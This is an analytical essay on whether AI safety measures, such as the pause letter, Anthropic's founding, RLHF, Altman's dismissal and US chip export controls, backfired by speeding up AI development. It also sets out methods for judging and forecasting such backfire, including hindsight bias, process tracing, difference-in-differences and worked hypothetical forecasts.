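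In Fudenberg and Koh's work, faster progress on safety favours pacing because it lets firms that are pacing grow faster, so they give up less by not racing. In Stafford and colleagues' work, a small safety improvement could encourage recklessness because it makes a dangerous product less dangerous to deploy. Safety research that lets pacing firms grow faster should do less to provoke a race, although even very fast safety progress does not rule one out.

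Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can race and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. If safety advances at half of full speed and the firm races in secret for six months, it gains a lead worth three months of work at full speed. In the middle range, pacing can survive only a short delay before the rival notices. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased systems would shorten that delay.

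Armstrong and colleagues thought knowledge of rivals was dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to what they see. Firms that can respond to each other have a reason to keep their promises. Since AI companies react to each other constantly, Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion seems the better guide for a pact between two leading firms. It may be a worse guide to a crowded field, because their model doesn't let a third firm enter while the first two hold back.

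They also assume a maximum speed. A rival already going at that speed cannot respond to a pause by going faster, so a one-sided pause can fail to delay the frontier but cannot accelerate it. Acceleration comes instead from actions that disrupt an existing pattern of restraint.

### An experiment with a small race

Unlike the firms in a mathematical model of a race, people sometimes miscalculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs.

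Each participant played a company with one competitor. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

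A player who won or tied could lose everything earned in the race to a "setback". The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

Under these rules, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to score less than two who always chose Safe in two of the groups. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Yet from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

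Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and these turned out to be wrong. Participants were no more cautious in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and their taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Participants in this group chose Unsafe more often, by a modest but statistically significant margin.

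The findings they emphasise came from exploratory analysis, so they had not registered them as predictions. The clearest is that people responded to their opponents' choices. If a player had just chosen Safe and the opponent had chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next were almost twice as high as if the opponent had chosen Safe. In the kind of analysis they had registered, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

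The evidence for the claim in their title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This effect was barely significant when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). The pattern seemed to reverse if a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe. In a simpler analysis that combined these situations, players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe slightly more often.

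The experiment also had no group without a competitor, so it cannot show that competition itself made people less careful. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to say one move caused the next, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone. People playing for £2 may also behave differently from executives with boards and investors.

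If people copy their opponents, both restraint and recklessness can spread. Participants were more likely to choose Safe after an opponent had done so. Among AI companies, this would make rebound negative, because one company's slowdown would lead others to slow down too.

### What separates strong reactions from weak ones

Commercial reactions seem strongest when a restriction leaves some rivals free to exploit it. American export controls on Nvidia left Huawei free to take over many of Nvidia's Chinese customers. SB 1047 would have covered all the largest developers, so none of them could have gained much by getting ahead of the others, and many fought it politically. Restrictions that cover more developers may therefore lead them to lobby more but race less.

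A restriction can cover rivals in different countries only if they both agree to it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging country promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep such a bargain without anyone enforcing it. But when the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of lead.

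A reaction also needs spare capacity. OpenAI could launch ChatGPT so quickly because it already had an unreleased chatbot. Chinese companies had strong reasons to replace Nvidia's chips, but a shortage of advanced memory held them back. Stafford and colleagues similarly find that a rival that is behind tends to wait if it is weak, but cuts corners if it is capable and badly wants to win.

Spare capacity can be political as well as technical. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, China could still speed up a great deal, so American talk of winning a race is riskier than it would be if China were already moving as fast as it could.

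Finally, people have less reason to reorganise around an action that is easy to reverse. OpenAI's brief training stoppages in 2026 gave rivals little reason to change their plans, although a longer freeze with a known end date would give developers time to stockpile chips. By contrast, nobody can withdraw a published method such as RLHF. Export controls fall in between, because Washington can lift them quickly but Chinese buyers know it can reimpose them. A factory that has spent years getting Chinese machines to work also has little reason to return to American ones.

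## How to tell real backfire from a story told afterwards

People tell backfire stories after they know what happened, when the outcome looks easier to predict than it was. Fischhoff measured this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) by giving students accounts of real events, most of them with false endings.

The students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave one of the endings as fact, a different one for each group. Fischhoff then asked everyone how likely each ending had been, judging by the passage.

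In one run of the experiment, students who had read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave the Gurkhas a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% from those who had read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and every time, knowing an ending made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

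Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Similarly, someone who knows that AI boomed after March 2023 may remember the headlines about the pause letter and forget that investors were already excited about ChatGPT.

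Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helps. When Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely on average than students who didn't know it. He also describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they overestimated how confident they had been in the outcomes they believed had happened. So someone who sincerely claims to have predicted a backfire may be misremembering.

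The exact numbers may not hold for other groups of people. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a catalogue of attempts to repeat well-known experiments, lists one successful attempt, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. But psychologists have found the same bias in many other settings, including medical diagnoses and labour disputes.

The best protection against hindsight is a record from before the outcome, such as the bets OpenAI's staff made on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, which were all far too low. Anyone who thinks Anthropic should have foreseen the boom that followed has to explain why people at OpenAI didn't.

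### Which stories people tell, and who tells them

People also remember the cases that seem to have gone wrong. AI has improved so quickly that almost any letter, law or resignation of the past few years came shortly before some impressive new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 safety measures have no effect, and that a record-breaking model happens to appear within a month of 20 of them. Critics could then tell 20 backfire stories with accurate dates, and nobody would write about the other 80. The seven cases are well known partly because somebody claimed that each one backfired, so they cannot show how often safety measures backfire.

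Many people who tell these stories gain from them, as Nvidia and Huawei do when they call export controls a failure. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes René Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm, saying that controls force "other ecosystems to grow up". It also quotes Gina Raimondo, whose department imposed the 2022 controls, saying that "export controls are working". Arm would benefit from freer trade with China, and Raimondo was defending her own policy. Either could still be right, but their opinions add little to the evidence.

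### Five questions to ask about a backfire story

If a trend began before the action, the action may still have made it steeper, so the comparison should be between growth rates before and after. OpenAI's valuation, for example, grew no faster after Sam Altman's dismissal than in the year before it, so there is no sign that the dismissal sped up its growth.

A stated reason is also better evidence when the people who reacted gave it at the time, in documents they did not expect the public to read. Altman's 2015 email to Elon Musk, about building AI before Google did, is good evidence of why they founded OpenAI. Musk's 2026 testimony is weaker evidence because by then he had a rival company and was asking for $134 billion in damages, as Legum (2026) reports in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*.

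The evidence for the story of ChatGPT's rushed launch is weaker on this question. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) relies on what four people remembered three and a half years later, after ChatGPT's success was known. The newspaper column from February 2023 is closer to the event but does not name Anthropic. Reuters opens by suggesting that without the two companies' rivalry, the AI boom "might not have arrived so quickly". Daily Sabah's version uses "spread" instead of "arrived", which fits the evidence better because the rush brought forward the launch, not the technology.

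One test is whether someone else would have done the same thing soon afterwards. Jaan Tallinn defends his investment in Anthropic by arguing that others would have put up the money. The test is most useful when we can estimate the date when it would have happened anyway, because that limits how much acceleration the action can have caused. For example, OpenAI had tentatively planned to launch in March 2023, which suggests that the rumour about Anthropic could have brought the launch forward by at most about four months.

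A comparable group that the action did not affect can show whether the change would have happened anyway. One example is solar cells, which China dominates without any American controls. CSIS also concludes from a 2024 review of China's chip industry by the research firm Bernstein that the complexity of a product and its market predicted China's progress better than the strictness of the controls did. But the United States tends to put the strictest controls on the most complex products, so the effects of complexity and strictness are hard to separate.

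Finally, a real backfire should come after the measure and at a plausible speed. Musk registered xAI before the pause letter appeared, so the letter cannot have led him to start the company. A company can release an already-built chatbot within weeks, but a new chip factory takes years. If Chinese chip output jumped a month after a new American rule, something else must have caused the jump. A real effect can still come before a measure, however, when people expect the measure and react early, as the memory-chip maker YMTC did.

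### Clues that must exist and clues that nearly prove the claim

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman only once, so researchers can't compare many such dismissals. For single cases like this, political scientists use process tracing, which means checking whether each step in the supposed chain of events left the evidence it should have.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. A claim that fails the test is rejected. If a rumour about Anthropic caused the rush to launch ChatGPT, Altman must have heard it before he gave the order. Reuters' sources say that he did, so the claim passes. But he could have heard the rumour and hurried for another reason, such as wanting feedback from users.

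A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a message from Altman that November saying that ChatGPT had to come out before Anthropic's chatbot. Nobody has published such a message, but its absence hardly weakens the claim, because executives often give such orders aloud.

Many clues are weaker than either of these because they fit more than one explanation. CSIS found that the three largest American makers of chipmaking machines increased their sales faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. This could mean that the controls did not push Chinese customers towards local suppliers. CSIS thinks it more likely that the customers were stockpiling, which would mean the controls did change their behaviour.

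Strong evidence can also support a claim other than backfire. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, in her sworn deposition for the 2026 trial, said Altman had falsely told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Her testimony supports the directors' complaint that they could not trust him, but it has no bearing on whether his dismissal sped up AI development. Hindsight bias can also distort sworn testimony, even though the threat of perjury charges discourages lying.

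### How far a clue should change a belief

An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* notes that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, which gives a rule for how much new evidence should change a belief. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the pause letter backfired, and a court then releases an email from April 2023 in which an investor gives the letter as one reason for funding an AI company. If such an email is three times as likely to turn up if the letter backfired as if it did not, their estimate should rise to about 56%.

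The odds of backfire start at 30 to 70. Multiplying the first number by three gives 90 to 70, so the new belief is:

90 ÷ (90 + 70) = 56%

The email makes backfire somewhat more likely than not, but it is far from proof. A second email, equally strong and from an unconnected investor, would raise the odds of backfire to 270:70, a probability of 79%. If the second investor was only repeating the first, the probability should stay near 56%. This is a problem for the reports about ChatGPT's launch, which may share sources.

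The same arithmetic shows why the two tests work so differently. The table again starts from a 30% belief and uses made-up probabilities of finding each clue.

| Clue | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking-gun test | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

Failing the hoop test almost rules the claim out, while failing to find the smoking gun barely weakens it. Hindsight can distort these probabilities too, because a clue seems stronger to someone who already knows the outcome. Researchers can reduce this distortion by writing down, before they look for a clue, how likely it would be under each explanation.

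### Comparing many companies

Economists usually compare restricted companies with unrestricted ones by a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose restricted companies raised their average research spending from $100 million to $150 million after a new rule, while unrestricted companies went from $80 million to $110 million. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two increases:

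(150 − 100) − (110 − 80) = $20 million

This estimate is right only if the restricted companies would also have added $30 million without the rule. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. They can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the rule, but not whether those trends would have stayed similar without it.

In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 kinds of product, but officials dropped 18 from the final version. This gave Liu and colleagues an unusually good comparison between Chinese firms that had imported restricted products and firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group raised its research spending by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3% relative to the second. Neither measure had been rising faster in the first group before 2007.

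The restricted and unrestricted firms may still have differed, because officials chose which products to drop based partly on their military usefulness and whether China could buy them elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues matched each restricted firm with a similar unrestricted one, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

They also found that Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies. The increase was only about 0.07 applications per supplier each year, because these firms had hardly patented in those fields before. The researchers had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records, so some suppliers may have won those customers because of the rule.

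Studies of more recent restrictions disagree. In *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), Cao, de Nicola and colleagues examined Chinese companies that American exporters need a licence to supply because they are on the US government's Entity List. Patent applications from the listed companies fell by 9.9% relative to those from similar companies. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. However, Chinese companies patented slightly more if they were in fields whose technology was used in the listed companies' fields.

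Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that listed companies increased neither their research spending nor their research intensity, which usually means spending as a share of sales. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* instead found that research intensity rose by 16.58% in the year after listing. The fact that intensity can rise simply because sales fall does not explain this disagreement, because the two papers differ on intensity itself.

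The 2007 rule may have affected patents differently because it took away products, which firms could try to replace. Companies on the Entity List also lost American colleagues who had helped them invent things. But none of these studies shows how many months sooner or later any AI capability arrived.

Even a carefully chosen comparison group can fail if another event at the same time affects the two groups differently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tracks how often programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied language-model projects and other projects in the weeks around four American policy events, including the October 2022 export controls. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after those controls and made programmers everywhere more interested in language models. Other kinds of project did not benefit in the same way, so comparing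 the two groups cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of ChatGPT.

### Grading the seven cases

The grades below rate the strength of the evidence that something sped up, not how much it sped up. "Fairly strong" means there is direct evidence of people reacting and a large change that fits their reaction. "Moderate" means there is good evidence for most of the chain, but the counterfactual is partly guesswork. "Weak" means the explanation is plausible but nobody has shown any acceleration, and "very weak" means the evidence points the other way or even the reaction is missing. Export controls have two rows because the evidence on chipmaking differs so much from the evidence on AI models.

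| Case | What may have sped up | Evidence | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings about AI | Models like GPT-3 | Moderate | Lower, if Google's records show that it was about to train a similar model anyway |
| Anthropic's founding | The public launch of ChatGPT | Moderate | Lower, if messages show that OpenAI had chosen the launch date before it heard the rumour |
| RLHF | Chatbots the public could use | Moderate | Lower, if users turn out to like chatbots with only ordinary fine-tuning just as much |
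| The 2023 pause letter | Investment and rival laboratories | Very weak | Higher, if an investor's or developer's records from 2023 give the letter as a reason for a new project |
| Altman's dismissal | OpenAI's fundraising and models | Weak | Higher, if board papers show that the old directors meant to block the restructuring or hold back a model |
| Chip export controls | Chinese chipmaking machines | Fairly strong | Lower, if Chinese factories with no fear of losing foreign suppliers switched to local machines just as fast |
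| Chip export controls | Chinese AI models | Very weak | Higher, if developers learned more from the chip shortage than they could have gained from extra chips |
| US safety rules | AI development, through looser regulation | Weak | Higher, if a company's records show that it began a training run early because it expected lighter rules |

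## How to forecast backfire before acting

A forecast recorded before the event avoids hindsight bias, but it is useful only if it is precise enough to be proven wrong. Several people predicted that efforts to slow AI or make it safer would backfire. They were often right about the direction, but few gave a date or estimated the size of the effect.

### Who predicted backfire, and what happened

The earliest warnings were about OpenAI. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which Demis Hassabis sent to Elon Musk, warned that publishing AI research would let the most careless developer set the pace. *Will OpenAI Inadvertently Create the Problem It Is Trying to Solve?* (2015) compared the plan to giving everyone the technology for a nuclear bomb. Both essays assumed that OpenAI would go on publishing its work, but it became much more secretive. A race did develop, though not mainly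 because of open publication.

Hoffman (2017) came closer in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that if OpenAI was doing research relevant to superintelligence, its existence made a race with DeepMind more likely, and its published results would help other competitors get started. Commenters replied that Facebook, Microsoft and others already had large AI laboratories, and that DeepMind's victory over a champion at the board game Go had done far more to start a race in Asia. Hoffman also thought it more likely that neither company's research was leading towards superintelligence, which now looks wrong. He gave no dates, so it is hard to say whether a race that became intense five years later confirms his forecast.

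The best-known criticisms of RLHF and of Anthropic's founding came after ChatGPT succeeded. The size of the reaction to safety legislation surprised even a co-sponsor of SB 1047.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, warned in the week of the 2023 pause letter that an uneven moratorium "might backfire". Other companies could use the six months to train models the size of GPT-4, and OpenAI might then attempt a larger training run than it had planned. The pause never happened, so nobody can check this forecast, or Nora Belrose's later one, against the outcome.

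Three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Understanding AI predicted that the company's best researchers would probably follow him to Microsoft and leave OpenAI "a shell of its former self". The next day's deal proved this wrong, though the article's forecast that Altman would emerge stronger was correct.

Export controls have attracted the most forecasts. In January 2023, Foreign Policy's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) called key parts of the new chip controls "likely to backfire" because they would speed up China's drive for independence. That month the chief executive of the toolmaker ASML said that Chinese companies would develop their own chipmaking machines if they could not buy them. "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there," he said in Bloomberg's *U.S. Sanctions Push China to Create Own Chip Tech* (2023). He gave no deadline, so his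 forecast can't be proven wrong. Foreign Policy's forecast has held up fairly well for chipmaking machines. One CSIS paper says the controls "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance, though that drive began before them.

Bolder claims were less accurate. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, declared after eleven months that the controls had failed, but three years later Huawei still produced only a few percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. The hosts of the All-In podcast aired a prediction that China would start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2025, but All-In Predictions (2025), a website that checks the podcast's forecasts, found no sign of this by the end of November. Some sceptics of China's progress were wrong too. After Huawei released a phone with a Chinese 7-nanometre chip in 2023, the national security website War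 on the Rocks published the view that SMIC was unlikely to be able to mass-produce such chips, but SMIC was doing so by late 2025.

Forecasts with probabilities and deadlines are easier to check. In *Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production*, DerMannOhneEigenschaften, a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, asked about progress before 2030. Forecasters later raised the chance of a 3-nanometre process from 81% to 91%, and of a 2-nanometre process from 28% to 50%. But even perfectly accurate forecasts on this question wouldn't show that the controls had backfired, because it doesn't cover what China would have achieved without them.

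### A forecast for an invented rule

A forecast of backfire can start with a list of everyone who might react, including the people the measure targets, rivals, investors, suppliers, employees, politicians and foreign governments. Forecasters can easily leave somebody out, as OpenAI's directors did when they failed to allow for Microsoft's response. For each group, the forecaster considers how much it wants to react, what means it has and how quickly it could act, then uses these to estimate the probability that it will react and how many months that would take.

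Suppose a US law will make American companies wait six months, starting in January 2028, before their next large training run. Without the law, one of them would build a system in January 2030 that can do a research chemist's work. If nobody reacted, the law would postpone this to July 2030. The best foreign developer is a year behind and would build one in January 2031. All the numbers in this example are made up.

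| Who might react | Motive | Spare capacity | Speed | Chance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI companies | Strong, to make up lost time | Idle chips and researchers | Weeks | 50% | Better methods recover 4 months |
| Their investors | Moderate, because profits come later | Money they can move elsewhere | Months | 20% | Spending cuts add 2 months |
| The foreign government | Strong, because it could take the lead | Plenty of money, fewer good chips | A year or more | 20% | A crash programme saves its developer 15 months |

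If the foreign government does nothing, the expected delay is 6 − (0.5 × 4) + (0.2 × 2) = 4.4 months. If it launches the crash programme, its developer finishes in October 2029, three months before anyone would have without the law. The expected net delay is therefore:

(0.8 × 4.4) − (0.2 × 3) = 2.9 months

Reactions cancel 3.1 of the original 6 months, so expected rebound is about 51%. The law probably works, but it has a 20% chance of backfiring.

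Only the last 3 of the crash programme's 15 months count, because the first 12 just bring the foreign developer to where the Americans would have been without the law.

The foreign government's decision is the hardest part to predict, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance of a crash programme | Expected net delay | Expected rebound | Chance of backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 months | 33% | 5% |
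| 20% | 2.9 months | 51% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.7 months | 88% | 50% |
| 70% | −0.8 months | 113% | 70% |

If the chance that the foreign government reacts is above about 59%, the law can be expected to speed up AI on average. But this assumes that the programme would be very effective. If a chip shortage limited the gain to 8 months, the foreign developer would finish in May 2030, and the law would still delay the capability by 3.2 months on average, even if the foreign government were certain to react. A forecaster would therefore learn more from that country's chip supply than from its leaders' speeches.

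Real policies can be just as sensitive to one estimate. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the chip controls' success depends on whether transformative AI is two or three years away or at least a decade away.

### Satellites without American parts

The probabilities in such a forecast are less arbitrary if they draw on how people reacted to similar measures elsewhere. One popular comparison is with American export controls on satellites. In 1998, after American companies had allegedly helped China find out why its rockets were failing, Congress put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons exports. In 2002 a French company, Alcatel Space, began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly built without the American parts that would have brought it under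 the rules.

The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, doubts that ITAR-free satellites caused the decline. The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the customer orders it, and the first ITAR-free satellite was not launched until April 2005. The dot-com crash had also bankrupted some of the American industry's customers. By 2013 the American share had reached 69%, although the ITAR export rules were still in force. The most profitable ITAR-free model also turned out to contain American parts.

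New orders should show a reaction sooner than launches do. According to an industry speech in Satellite Today (2000), the American share of contracts for large commercial satellites was 75% between 1995 and 1999, but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. Seven months is a short period in a business with few orders, and the speaker wanted looser rules. But some customers did leave. The Space Review reports that Arabsat ordered two satellites from a European manufacturer in 2003, mainly because it feared American export rules would delay delivery.

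CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* treats this history as one of several cases in which Washington underestimated other countries' ability to find substitutes. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* concludes that satellite controls slowed rivals but could not stop them, and that such controls work best when production is concentrated in a few places. Their effect also fades as a technology becomes common. The two accounts are compatible, since a rule can cost American companies sales and still delay a rival country. The satellite case suggests that controls on AI chips, whose production is highly concentrated, would delay rivals temporarily.

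### How often sanctions build an industry

There is no agreed figure for how often sanctions strengthen the industries they target. Even studies of how American restrictions affected Chinese companies' patents have found effects in both directions, so a forecaster who had read only one of them would be much too confident.

The longest precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that the Soviet Union still got key technologies. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had surprisingly advanced propellers, made partly with imported machine tools. A leaky embargo causes less delay, but it also gives the target less reason to build its own industry. The study expects controls on China to leak as well, because China is better at getting around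 them and the allies have less reason to cooperate than they did during the Cold War.

CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* rejects the comparison between chip controls on China and Cold War export controls on the Soviet Union. Cold War technologies were often bulky and slow to change, so they were easier to track than chips, and the Soviet Union traded little with the United States. China is also far more innovative than the Soviet Union was. If so, the Soviet record is little help in predicting whether China will replace what it can't buy.

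### The green paradox

People can also react to a rule before it exists. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called one version of this the green paradox. An oil field owner who expects strict climate rules in 20 years knows that oil left in the ground may become impossible to sell, and so pumps more now. The price falls, and people burn more oil. *Fossil Fuel Extraction and Climate Policy* (Österle, 2012) explains that Sinn derived this result in 2008 from a basic model of a limited resource with a tax that rises over time.

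Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, give a simplified example with an interest rate of 3%. Without a law, oil use would take until about 2110 to fall by 83%. A law that requires this cut by 2050 blocks some of the sales planned for the sixty years after 2050, so owners sell that oil earlier.

Norman and Schlenker tested the idea on the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but never passed. A prediction market provided daily estimates of the bill's chances. When those chances rose, oil prices for delivery up to two years later tended to fall. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil use at the time by 2%, and that the debate alone added roughly one day's worth of world consumption. An earlier version of the study estimated that passage would have raised oil use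 by 2–4%.

Other economists found that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019, whereas the green paradox would predict an increase. Both findings could be right if companies emptied existing wells faster but spent less on new ones.

An AI company that expects a limit on large training runs could similarly start a run early or cut its testing short. It can probably bring forward less activity than an oil company can, because its chips are already busy and nobody can store unused computing time. But a long gap between announcing a rule and enforcing it, like the 18 months in the proposed SAFE AI Act, gives companies more time to order extra chips.

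### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful forecast can mislead if only the most optimistic forecasters act. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want to do good, any one of whom can take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, one person's mistake is enough for it to happen. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. For instance, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 one landowner did, thinking that a few would do little harm.

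If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the estimates typically miss by about 1 (a standard deviation of 1). Then p, the chance that any one person wrongly estimates the value as positive and acts, is 16%. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

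Many rich people could have started an AI laboratory in 2015. Those who did were probably among the most optimistic about the idea, so they were more likely than the others to have underestimated how rivals would react.

The curse works in reverse when everyone has to cooperate. If a pause has a true value of +1 but needs all five leading companies, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses. Real companies also have commercial reasons to refuse, which the model does not include.

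One remedy is to require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it alone. In an example in which most actions have a value close to zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse isn't inherent in collective action, since people who allow for it can avoid much of the harm. A group can also decide together. In 1974 American biologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers, and a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines the following February.

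*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people already face too much pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries, but suspect that we remember the successes better than the failures. The reply recommends arguing from specific harms instead of general caution. For backfire, that means naming who would react and how.

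### Safeguards

In a conditional forecast, forecasters estimate when a capability will arrive if a law passes and when it will arrive if the law fails. The difference between the two dates is a first estimate of the law's effect. It can mislead, because Congress might be more likely to pass the law after a serious accident, which would slow companies down anyway. Forecasters can reduce this problem by specifying the circumstances, or by making both forecasts just before a close vote. Governments already have some experience with such methods. CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry* describes a public forecasting project that became part of a programme to support US government decisions.

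Choosing indicators before acting also helps, because it stops people from picking convenient ones later. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips*, forecasters predicted a figure that SMIC publishes in its accounts. That figure was 18.6% in the last quarter of 2021. DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023), in *SMIC 8 equivalent wafers shipped in 2024*, asked how many wafers the company would ship in each quarter of 2024. For the invented American law, Congress could track the foreign government's AI budget and chip purchases, and agree in advance to review the law if either doubled within a year.

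Small, reversible steps limit the damage if a forecast is wrong. A three-month trial of the law would give foreign leaders less reason to launch a crash programme. But a small step can serve as a warning, as the early American measures against ZTE and Huawei did, and give opponents time to prepare. Small steps are therefore safer when people react to the burden of a rule than when they react to the further rules it leads them to expect.

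How long a measure is likely to last matters too. *We're Not Ready* distinguishes a firm ban on scaling up AI, which its author would support even if enforcement were weak at first, from a pause based on executive orders that the next president would probably overturn. The author has very low confidence in this judgment.

The people who might react often know best what they would do. OpenAI's directors could have asked Microsoft how it would respond before they dismissed Altman, but Microsoft might have warned him. When secrecy matters, former employees or people who have negotiated with the company may be able to predict its response. Consultation can also improve an intervention's design. Planned Obsolescence favored outside audits of every new generation of models over a pause that would have bound only OpenAI, because audits would burden all developers.

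### When fear of backfire becomes a reason never to act

Anyone can imagine a chain of reactions that would make a measure backfire, so rejecting measures on that basis alone would rule out all regulation. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose puts the burden of proof on advocates of a pause, because governments do not pause most technologies. This is a reasonable default when there is little evidence about either choice, but doing nothing also has consequences that are hard to foresee.

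In the invented example, Congress could reject the law because of the 20% chance that it would bring the capability forward by three months, but it would then give up an 80% chance of a delay averaging 4.4 months. To justify that choice on timing alone, a month of acceleration would have to do nearly six times as much harm as a month of delay does good. Someone might defend that ratio if the foreign developer were much more reckless than the American ones, but they should say so and give their reasons.

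Fear of backfire also biases the record. People tell stories about laws that provoked a reaction, but rarely about laws that nobody proposed for fear of one. If Scott Wiener had foreseen the campaign against SB 1047, he might never have introduced the bill, and nobody would have known that his caution had probably prevented California's later safety law.
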